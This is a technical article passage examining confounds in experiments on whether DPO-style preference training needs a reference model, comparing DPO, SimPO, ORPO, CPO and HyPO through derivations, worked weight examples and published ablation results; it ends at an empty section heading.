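# Confounds in experiments testing whether preference training needs a reference model

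## What the reference model does and what it means to need it

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. The model has already learned to write by predicting text, and developers now adjust it using judgments by people or another model about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) are the best-known methods. Both usually compare the model in training with a frozen copy of its starting point, called the reference model. Since 2023, researchers have published several methods that omit this comparison, and experimental results conflict on whether removing the reference model raises or lowers scores.

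What such an experiment removes depends on where the reference model sits in the mathematics, and RLHF and DPO put it in different places.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with response $y$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. A 100-token response whose tokens have an average log-probability of −1 has a total log-probability of −100.

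Most pipelines begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers continue to train a pretrained model on good example responses to produce the SFT model. In the classic recipe, they then sample two responses to each prompt from the SFT model and have labellers choose between them. Each choice yields a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ ($w$ for "win" and $l$ for "lose").

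The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns these choices into something a training run can optimise. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

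When two responses have equal rewards, a labeller has a 50% chance of preferring either one. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance of being preferred is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. In RLHF, developers train a second network, the reward model, to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. Since only the difference counts, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predictions, and the derivation of DPO relies on this.

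### The penalty in RLHF

Once the reward model exists, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards higher scores. The trouble is that the reward model learned from responses of a certain kind, mostly samples from the SFT model, and its scores mean little elsewhere. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

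$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

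To estimate the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, one samples responses from the policy, takes the log of how much more probable each is under the policy than under the reference model, and averages. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If a policy stops producing responses that held half of the reference model's probability and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) aimed for 8 nats in one experiment with 24-token continuations. At 8 nats, the policy's continuations are on (geometric) average about 3,000 times as probable as they were before training.

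The coefficient beta ($\beta$) sets how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model, but it does not determine how far the model moves. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same beta and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values.

The form of the penalty has hardly changed since. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), applied it at each token, measured against the SFT model. This was meant to limit over-optimisation, where further training raises the reward model's score while true quality falls. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes the same arrangement, in which the reward usually comes at the end of the response and the penalty is spread over its tokens.

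Ziegler and colleagues also tried leaving the penalty out. They used a classifier as the reward, which rated continuations of book excerpts for positive sentiment. The policy started from the same language model as in their other runs. By the end of training, it wrote the same string of gibberish, full of "instantly" and "easily", after every excerpt in their published samples, and the classifier rated the output 99.97% positive. They then tried an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output without comparing it to any other model, and got gibberish again.

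### How DPO absorbs the penalty

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the RLHF objective and derives, in three steps, a method that needs neither the reward model nor reinforcement learning.

The objective has an exact solution if the policy may be any distribution at all. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation, for each prompt, of

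$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) - \log Z(x),$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all responses. It makes the probabilities add up to one, and it depends on the prompt but not on the policy. A KL divergence has its minimum, zero, when its two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

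Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, and B's reward is higher by 1. Under the formula, the best policy gives B a probability of 40% when $\beta = 1$, 65% when $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% when $\beta = 0.1$. The best policy stays near the reference model when $\beta$ is high and depends almost entirely on the reward when $\beta$ is low.

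For a real language model nobody can compute $Z(x)$ at reasonable cost, because the sum runs over every possible text. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So the reward of a response is beta times a log-ratio, plus an amount that is the same for all responses to the prompt.

The last step puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the difference between two rewards counts there, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both, so it cancels. What remains contains only the policy and the reference model, and one can train the policy on it directly:

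$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

averaged over all preference pairs.

### One fixed number per pair

The expression inside $\sigma$, the logit, becomes easier to read after a change of order. Write $\Delta_\theta$ for the policy margin, the policy's log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference margin, the same difference under the reference model. Then

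$$\text{logit} = \beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The code in Rafailov and colleagues' appendix performs this subtraction. The reference model is frozen and the two responses in each pair stay the same, so $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is one fixed number per pair and only $\Delta_\theta$ changes during training. A developer could compute these fixed numbers, store them with the data and delete the reference model before training begins.

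Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100, as can easily happen when the chosen response is longer. The reference margin is then −20. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so its margin is also −20 and the logit is zero. Leaving out the reference margin amounts to setting it to zero for every pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the logit would then start at −2.

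This matters because of the gradient, the direction and size of each training step. In DPO it is

$$-\beta\, \sigma(-\text{logit})\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The reference model appears only in the weight $\sigma(-\text{logit})$. At the start of a DPO run, every pair has a weight of 0.5. Without the reference margin, the pair above starts at 0.88 and a pair with a reference margin of +20 starts at 0.12, so the loss gives about seven times as much weight to the pair that the starting model ranks incorrectly. That pair also keeps a high weight for longer. In DPO, its weight falls to 0.12 once the policy margin has risen by 20, from −20 to 0. Without the reference margin, the policy margin has to rise by 40.

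The reference model in DPO thus determines how strongly each pair affects the update and when that effect fades. In RLHF, the policy generates new responses throughout training, and the penalty applies to the log-ratio of each one, so if the policy drifts into strange text, that text appears in the samples and is penalized. DPO, by contrast, is an offline method that trains on a fixed set of responses, without sampling from the current policy. In the example, training might lower the log-probabilities of both responses to −150 or raise both to −90. The policy margin is zero in either case, so the loss is the same. If both fall, the lost probability goes to responses that are in no pair, and the loss does not depend on which responses gain it.

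*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives a general proof that losses such as DPO keep the policy close to the reference model only on the data, and that if the reference model covers the space of responses poorly, the trained policy's KL divergence from it has no upper bound. The usual claim that DPO is equivalent to RLHF requires the much stronger premise that the learned log-ratio matches the true reward for every prompt and response, including those nobody labelled. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) reports a milder effect in practice, finding that DPO lowered token probabilities in general.

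The gibberish of 2019 is therefore evidence about RLHF, but we can infer little from it about DPO, where the term an experimenter would remove is different and weaker.

### Starting point and objective term

The SFT model can have two roles in preference training. It supplies the policy's initial parameters, and it may also supply the reference margins or the KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice, in which one SFT model fills both roles. Perhaps for this reason, people often speak of the two roles as one.

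A reference-free loss uses only the policy's own probabilities. This removes the reference model from the objective, but training still starts from the SFT model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), whose *SimPO* is the best-known reference-free loss, trained from SFT or instruction-tuned models, as is usual. They report that their policies stayed at a low KL divergence from the starting model although the loss has no term that penalizes divergence. A policy that starts at the SFT model and takes a limited number of small steps will not move far from it. "Reference-free" therefore describes only the loss, and no experiment of this kind shows what happens to a policy without a good starting point.

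Experiments can also vary the objective term while keeping the starting point fixed. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model by DPO with a different, stronger model as the reference. Its best score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to about 800 instructions with GPT-4's, rose from 16.25 to 20.25. For Tulu 2, a model built on Llama 2, the same replacement lowered the best score from 10.46 to 7.85. So changing the objective term can raise or lower the score even when the initialisation stays the same.

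### What "need" can mean

The sentence "preference training needs a reference model" can be read as at least four different claims, and an experiment that settles one may not bear on the others.

The bluntest claim is that training collapses without the reference term. This can be tested without a benchmark, by training without the term and counting how much of the output is repetition or nonsense. Besides the RLHF case from 2019, there is an offline case from Rafailov and colleagues, who tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. On summarisation, it produced the word "when" over and over. But this baseline lacks the weight $\sigma(-\text{logit})$ as well as the reference model, so nothing shrinks its updates as the margin between the responses grows, and Rafailov and colleagues blamed the unconstrained lowering of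 probabilities. Training can also collapse with a reference term. Liu and colleagues saw ordinary DPO degenerate on Tulu 2 with beta at 0.005. As a general law about offline losses, the claim is already false, since SimPO and several other reference-free methods train without collapsing.

A more modest claim is that the best achievable score is lower without a reference model. A single run per method can't establish this, so the experimenter has to tune each loss equally thoroughly and compare the best results. In reinforcement learning it is also common, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes, to compare methods at the same KL distance from the initial model, because a small gain in reward may not justify a large move away from it.

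The policy may also lose abilities that the preference data never exercise. For example, it might get better at chat but worse at math. Win rates on chat prompts would not reveal this, so one has to test abilities such as arithmetic, factual knowledge and coding before and after training. The InstructGPT work suggests that staying close to the SFT model and retaining earlier learning are separate matters, since one variant used both a KL penalty and a second term, with its own coefficient, that kept training the policy on pretraining text.

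The remaining claim is that training without a reference model can perhaps do as well, but only after much more tuning. To test this, one has to count how many of all the learning rates and betas tried come within, say, a point of the best result. Suppose a reference-free loss equals DPO's best score at one learning rate in ten and fails at the other nine. That would refute the claim that a reference model is needed to reach the best score, but support the claim about tuning, so two papers could draw opposite conclusions from the same runs.

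### Two results in conflict

A confound is something that changes together with the thing under test and could produce the result by itself. Suppose a team removes the reference model and doubles the number of preference pairs in the same run, and the score goes up. The extra data might account for all of the gain, or the removal might, or the removal might have lowered the score while the extra data raised it by more. Repeating the same design would not distinguish these cases. The team needs a run with the extra data and the reference model still in place.

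The two results that people most readily cite against each other are both from 2024. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO, which uses no reference model, beats DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical queries. Liu and colleagues report that DPO with a well-chosen beta scores 16.25 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 12.84 for the same loss without the reference model.

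The argument remains unsettled. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) still treats keeping and removing the reference model as rival positions, and proposes a compromise that applies the reference term only to some pairs. The two 2024 results concern different losses, so they do not contradict each other as they stand. SimPO also divides each log-probability by the response's length and requires the chosen response to score higher by a fixed margin, while the reference-free loss that Liu and colleagues tested does neither.

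## Other changes that come with removing the reference

The best-known reference-free losses remove the reference margin from DPO and add something else. When one of them does better or worse than DPO, the removal, the addition, or both may be responsible. The bare reference-free loss, which removes the margin and adds nothing, appears mostly as a comparison arm in research papers.

### The losses side by side

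The policy assigns log-probabilities $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ to the chosen and rejected responses, which are $n_w$ and $n_l$ tokens long. The policy margin $\Delta_\theta$ is $\ell_w - \ell_l$. The table follows the formulas that Meng and colleagues give for SimPO and competing methods. CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization, 2024) was introduced for machine translation, and ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization, 2024) was introduced to combine SFT and preference training in one stage.

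| Loss | Formula for one pair | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_\theta - \beta\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$ | Nothing; it keeps the reference margin |
| Bare reference-free loss | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_\theta\big)$ | Nothing |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_w/n_w - \beta\,\ell_l/n_l - \gamma\big)$ | Length normalisation and a target margin |
| CPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_\theta\big) - \lambda\,\ell_w$ | A supervised term on the chosen response |
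| ORPO | $-\ell_w/n_w - \lambda\log\sigma\big(o_w - o_l\big)$ | A supervised term, length normalisation, and odds instead of probabilities |

In ORPO, $o$ is the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p = \exp(\ell/n)$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

Length normalisation divides a response's log-probability by its number of tokens. Longer responses tend to have lower total log-probabilities, so under the bare loss, a pair whose chosen response is longer tends to start with a negative margin. Training can correct this by making long responses more probable in general, and Meng and colleagues warn that this overcompensation can make the output degenerate. They also argue that the average log-probability is close to the quantity that guides text generation, whereas DPO's log-ratio is not. After DPO training, the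 chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of their training pairs.

Normalising by length also changes the scale of beta. A typical beta for SimPO is 2, which gives each token's log-probability a coefficient of 0.01 in a 200-token response. DPO gives it the same coefficient with a beta of 0.01.

The target margin $\gamma$ increases the required gap between the chosen and rejected responses by the same amount for every pair. In their Mistral-Base runs, Meng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2 and $\gamma$ to 1.6. The logit then reaches zero only when the chosen response's average token log-probability is 0.8 nats above the rejected one's, which means the geometric mean of its token probabilities is about 2.2 times as high.

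The supervised term in CPO and ORPO is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response. The preference term has less effect as the policy margin grows, but the supervised term keeps raising the chosen response's probability regardless of the margin. This helps prevent both responses from becoming less probable while the margin between them widens.

### Which pairs carry the most weight

Deleting the reference margin shifts training effort towards pairs that the starting model ranks incorrectly, as the earlier example with reference margins of −20 and +20 nats showed. SimPO's additions partly undo this shift, and how much they undo depends on where the reference margin comes from. It may come from a difference in length. If the chosen response has 120 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and both have an average log-probability of −1 per token, the margin is −20 nats, but length normalisation removes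 it because the averages are equal. The margin may also come from the starting model finding one response less likely per token. If both responses have 100 tokens and the averages are −1.2 for the chosen response and −1.0 for the rejected one, the margin is again −20 nats, but normalisation does not remove it.

| Pair at the start of training | Reference margin | DPO | Bare loss | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
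| Chosen response longer, equal averages | −20 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Chosen response shorter, equal averages | +20 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Equal lengths, chosen less likely per token | −20 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Equal lengths, chosen more likely per token | +20 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.77 |

These are weights for a beta of 0.1 in DPO and the bare loss, and for the Mistral-Base settings in SimPO. Where length causes the margin, SimPO treats the two pairs alike, as DPO does. Where it does not, some difference remains, but far less than under the bare loss. (The weights are not the whole update, since SimPO also divides each response's gradient by its length, while in DPO longer responses produce larger updates.)

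Measurements on trained models are consistent with this. Meng and colleagues computed the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability on held-out data, and found 0.34 for SimPO, 0.59 for DPO and 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation. The SFT model's correlation was similar to SimPO's. The reference margin in DPO therefore already acts as a partial length correction, and a loss that drops it needs another length correction.

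### What SimPO's ablation can separate

An ablation removes one component of a method at a time. Meng and colleagues ablated SimPO in two settings, both with 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. In Mistral-Base, they trained the SFT model themselves and used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with responses from several other models. In Mistral-Instruct, they started from a released chat model, sampled five responses to each prompt from it, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst.

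On Mistral-Base, SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2, 6.4 points above DPO's 15.1%. This metric statistically removes the judge's estimated preference for longer answers. Removing length normalisation, one of SimPO's two additions, lowered its score by 9.6 points to 11.9%, below DPO. Setting the other addition, the target margin, to zero lowered it by 4.7 points to 16.8%. Without normalisation, the model wrote repetitive answers about a quarter longer than SimPO's. Longer answers can't fully explain the drop, because on Mistral-Instruct removing normalisation lowered the score by 13 points while the answers became slightly shorter.

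This ablation shows that SimPO needs its additions. Isolating the effect of removing the reference model also requires testing DPO with the same additions, which the original comparison did not do. In a July 2024 appendix, Meng and colleagues ran part of that test by training DPO with length normalisation and DPO with a target margin, but not DPO with both. Including or omitting the reference model, length normalisation and the target margin gives eight possible losses, and the paper has results for six.

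| Reference margin | Length normalisation | Target margin | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (DPO) | No | No | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| No (bare loss) | No | No | – | – |
| No | Yes | No | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| No | No | Yes | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| No (SimPO) | Yes | Yes | 21.5 | 32.1 |

On Mistral-Base, DPO with length normalisation comes within half a point of SimPO, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of about one point that the paper reports for raw win rates in this setting. A method that keeps the reference model can therefore achieve almost all of SimPO's published advantage there.

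The table also contains four comparisons in which only the reference margin changes, and removing it lowers the score in three of them. On Mistral-Base, the score falls by 4.2 points when both losses have length normalisation and by 3.3 when both have a target margin. On Mistral-Instruct, it falls by 3.9 points when both have a target margin but rises by 9.2 when both have length normalisation. In the headline comparison, by contrast, the reference-free SimPO beats DPO in both settings, by 6.4 and 5.3 points.

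I don't put much weight on the exact sizes. The appendix lists search ranges for DPO and SimPO but none for the modified DPO losses, so some of these may have been run with poor hyperparameters, and each result appears to come from one training run. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference between the settings to the data. Chosen responses in the Mistral-Base data show a strong length bias, which normalisation can counteract, whereas chosen and rejected responses in the Mistral-Instruct data have similar lengths. The similar lengths may explain why normalisation did not help DPO on Mistral-Instruct, but they hardly explain a loss of 5 points.

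RainbowPO (2025), a later loss, comes close to the missing arm. It keeps the reference model, normalises by length, and mixes the reference policy with an idealised one that has a constant margin. This mixture is not the same as a reference margin plus a target margin, so RainbowPO doesn't match the missing arm exactly. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* compares it with DPO and SimPO on base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, after a small search over learning rates and betas for each method. Averaged over the four models, the length-controlled win rates are 30.7 for DPO, 35.6 for SimPO and 35.3 for RainbowPO. A loss with a reference model and additions similar to SimPO's thus performed about as well as SimPO, as one would expect if the additions account for most of SimPO's lead over DPO.

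### What the supervised term does

With ORPO and CPO, the addition can push the result the other way. On Mistral-Base, Meng and colleagues measured 14.7 for ORPO and 9.8 for CPO, both below DPO. A reader might take this as evidence that preference training needs a reference model.

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of ORPO's supervised term. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with SFT, then trained the resulting model separately with full ORPO, ORPO's preference term alone, and DPO. They tried several learning rates for ORPO with and without the supervised term. The length-controlled win rates were 13.4% for full ORPO, 24.1% for the preference term alone and 23.4% for DPO, with standard deviations below 0.9 percentage points.

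Someone who ran only full ORPO and DPO would have found a deficit of 10 points and might have blamed the missing reference model. With the supervised term gone, the deficit disappears, although there is still no reference model in the loss. The supervised term seems to have been redundant here, as the model had already been through SFT on the same dataset. It may also duplicate part of the preference term. If $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the mean token probabilities from the definition of ORPO, one can expand the preference term into

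$$-\log\sigma(o_w - o_l) = -\log p_w - \log(1-p_l) + \log\big(p_w(1-p_l) + p_l(1-p_w)\big)$$

and its first part, $-\log p_w$, is already a length-normalised SFT loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues had predicted from this that ORPO would do better without the extra term.

Meng and colleagues ran the reverse experiment by adding a supervised term to SimPO. On an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, this reduced the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4% but raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 55.7% to 64.1%. The supervised term is therefore a confound that makes reference-free training look worse than it is on chat benchmarks, at least when training starts from an SFT model, but may make it look better than it is on maths.

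### The closest swap

Liu and colleagues tested the bare loss, the empty row in the table above that most directly concerns the reference model. They started from a Mistral 7B SFT model and trained on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs for three epochs, choosing checkpoints by validation loss. Between arms, they changed only the expression used as the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, and they reported each loss at its best beta. The expression is the log-ratio between policy and reference model for DPO, and the policy's log-probability for the bare loss.

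A third arm used the log-probability of the prompt given the response, $\log p(x \mid y)$. By Bayes' theorem, this amounts to DPO with a different reference, the SFT model's probability of the response without the prompt. This reference still contains information about the fluency and typical length of text, but none about which response suits the prompt.

| Loss | Score | Ranking accuracy | Average length | Best beta |
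|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 | – |
| DPO | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 | 0.01 |
| Bare reference-free loss | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 | 100 |
| Reference without the prompt | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 | 0.01 |

The score is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and ranking accuracy is the share of validation pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher probability. Without the reference model, answers were about twice as long as DPO's, though Liu and colleagues do not give a unit for length, and the score was 3.4 points lower.

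The bare loss produced the best ranking and the worst answers of the three trained models, which may be partly due to its best beta, 100. At that beta, a policy margin of −20 gives a logit of −2,000 and a weight of practically 1, while a margin of +20 gives a weight of practically 0. Training therefore relies almost entirely on pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly, and a pair stops having much effect soon after its order is right. This should improve ranking accuracy. DPO at its best beta, 0.01, trains on nearly all pairs, so the two best configurations differ in more than the reference margin.

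Prompt-blind references brought response length close to DPO's (389 against 359) but recovered only 0.8 points of the 3.4-point gap in score. If this result holds up, the reference model's length correction is not the main reason DPO scored higher here, and its information about which responses fit the prompt also contributes.

To explain the long answers, Liu and colleagues examined the end-of-sequence token, which a model produces when it has finished. The bare loss pushed this token's log-probability to more extreme values than DPO did, but the difference between its log-probability after chosen and after rejected responses was smaller, so the bare loss separated good endings from bad ones less well. They took this as a sign that the reference term stabilises training.

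Meng and colleagues' results give some independent support for the size of the effect. In their Mistral-Base setting, which uses nearly the same starting model and data, DPO with a target margin beats the reference-free loss with a target margin by 3.3 points (neither has length normalisation). Still, Liu and colleagues made their comparison on one 7-billion-parameter model and one benchmark with an AI judge, and gave no error estimates for the scores. They used a second model, Tulu 2, only in their other experiments.

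### Removing the reference leaves a uniform one

The swap is less clean in theory than it looks in the code. Liu and colleagues prove that the bare loss corresponds to an objective with a regulariser of its own. This is the maximum-entropy objective of reinforcement learning:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \beta\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big), \qquad H(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

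The entropy $H$ is high when a policy spreads its probability over many responses and zero when it always gives the same one. The proof repeats the derivation of DPO with the reference model missing, so the ideal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The remaining steps are the same as for DPO and end in the bare loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_\theta)$. Liu and colleagues also show that this form can represent every reward function that the Bradley-Terry model can distinguish, so the bare loss is no less expressive than DPO.

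If responses have a maximum length, an entropy bonus is the same, up to a constant, as a KL penalty towards a distribution that gives every response equal probability. In this sense, the bare loss is DPO with a uniform reference model. In the earlier two-response example, the reference model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. If both have the same reward, DPO's ideal policy keeps the 80:20 split, while the maximum-entropy policy moves to 50:50. If B's reward is higher by 1 and beta is 1, B gets 40% under DPO's objective and 73% under maximum entropy.

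A uniform distribution over all possible texts is a very bad language model, though this isn't apparent with only two responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000 times as many sequences of 101 tokens as of 100, so nearly all of the probability lies on the longest texts, and nearly all of those are nonsense. A real training run starts from an SFT model and ends far from the uniform distribution, and the loss is computed only on the pairs in the data. But a pull toward longer texts is consistent with the long answers that Liu and colleagues measured. In online RLHF, where the policy is trained on its own output, Ziegler and colleagues' entropy bonus led to gibberish in 2019.

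So the comparison between 16.25 and 12.84 is between two regularisers, only one of which contains information about what good text looks like. It supports the claim that an informative reference beats an uninformative one, but it can't show what happens without a regulariser.

### Can a fixed margin stand in for the reference?

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, extend the derivation from the maximum-entropy objective to SimPO by making $\beta$ smaller for longer responses and subtracting a target margin, $\gamma$. They state that both steps are practical repairs that do not follow from the theory. They also suggest that $\gamma$ takes the place of $\beta\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, since DPO's logit is $\beta\Delta_\theta - \beta\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and SimPO's ends in $-\gamma$. On this view, SimPO replaces a margin that varies from pair to pair with a constant.

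Çağatan and Akgün suggest that in offline training the reference model mainly supplies a bounded margin and does little to control the policy's distribution. Their evidence is a plot of reference margins during DPO training of Pythia 1B, a small research model, in which the margins stayed within a fairly narrow range.

However, the plot shows batch averages, which vary much less than the margins of single pairs. If the margins of single pairs have a standard deviation of 20 nats, the averages of random batches of 64 pairs have a standard deviation of 2.5 nats. A narrow band in the plot is therefore compatible with large differences between pairs, and these differences determine the weights.

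Gamma and the reference margin also often differ in sign. Gamma is positive, so it raises the threshold for every pair, while a negative reference margin lowers it. In Liu and colleagues' SFT model, the chosen response had the higher probability in only 43.5% of validation pairs, so the reference margin was negative for more than half of them. For those pairs, DPO and SimPO move the threshold in opposite directions.

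Meng and colleagues' table offers a more direct test, because it shows what each kind of margin adds to the same loss. On Mistral-Base, the reference-free loss with length normalisation and no target margin scores 16.8. Adding the reference margin raises this to 21.0 and adding a target margin raises it to 21.5, so the two look interchangeable there. In line with this, adding a target margin to ordinary DPO barely changed the score (15.1 to 15.2), and Meng and colleagues suggest that DPO gains little because it already has a margin for each pair. On Mistral-Instruct, however, the target margin raises the starting score from 30.9 to 32.1, while the reference margin lowers it to 21.7. Since the two have opposite effects there, the target margin, which is a constant, can hardly be a stand-in for the reference margin.

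Replacing the reference margin with a fixed gamma may work in some settings, perhaps where the reference margin's average matters more than its variation. Increasing gamma also has drawbacks. Meng and colleagues found that as they increased it, more held-out pairs were ordered correctly, but the win rate rose and then fell, and the chosen responses became less probable. The best values they report range from 0.3 to 1.6 in their four main settings. Çağatan and Akgün note that a fixed margin cannot adapt to easy and hard pairs. They also found that maximum-entropy training was often unstable online, so any benefit SimPO gets from the margin may depend on a fixed dataset.

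### Keeping the reference for some pairs

If the reference margin helps on some pairs and hurts on others, one can remove it selectively. *Mitigating Mismatch* does this with Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), which replaces $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the DPO loss with $\max\{0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}\}$. When the reference model prefers the chosen response, the loss is ordinary DPO. When it prefers the rejected one, the reference margin becomes zero and the loss for that pair no longer depends on the reference.

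The change is meant to prevent what the paper calls premature satisfaction. Suppose beta is 1, the reference margin is −3 and training has raised the policy margin to −1. The policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability, but its margin is 2 above the reference model's, so DPO's weight has dropped to 0.12. With the clipped margin, the weight is 0.73, and training keeps pushing the policy margin up. In the running example, with a beta of 0.1, HyPO gives the pair at −20 a starting weight of 0.88, as the bare loss does, and the pair at +20 a starting weight of 0.50, as DPO does.

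On UltraFeedback, about 45% of preference pairs have a negative reference margin even when the reference is a Llama 3 8B model already trained with SimPO, and the share is larger for weaker references.

One experiment isolated the effect of clipping by training the same Llama 3 8B SFT model with DPO and with HyPO, using the usual DPO hyperparameters for both. HyPO's answers won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO's on AlpacaEval 2, and the share of evaluation pairs that the policy ranked correctly rose from 55.9% with DPO to 60.4% with HyPO. Since nothing else in the loss changed, this is among the cleanest evidence so far that the reference margin can do harm on particular pairs. The paper acknowledges the risk that, where a label is wrong and the reference model rightly disagrees with it, HyPO trains harder on the error than DPO would.

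The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a version that also uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference and requires an additional fixed margin of 10 nats. In the ablation on Llama 3, this full method beats DPO by 8.9 points, averaged over length-controlled and raw win rates. Without the two additions, the gain is 4.7 points, so clipping accounts for roughly half of the full method's gain.

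The ablation also changes the comparison with reference-free training. Full HyPO beats SimPO on length-controlled win rate for both Llama 3 models, 34.7 to 30.7 for the base version and 49.5 to 46.0 for the instruction-tuned one. With the SFT model as the reference and the fixed margin kept, HyPO scores 29.3 and 45.3, slightly below SimPO, though it stays ahead on raw win rates. HyPO's length-controlled lead over SimPO, the best-known reference-free loss, therefore depends on using a reference model trained with SimPO.

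## Unequal hyperparameter tuning

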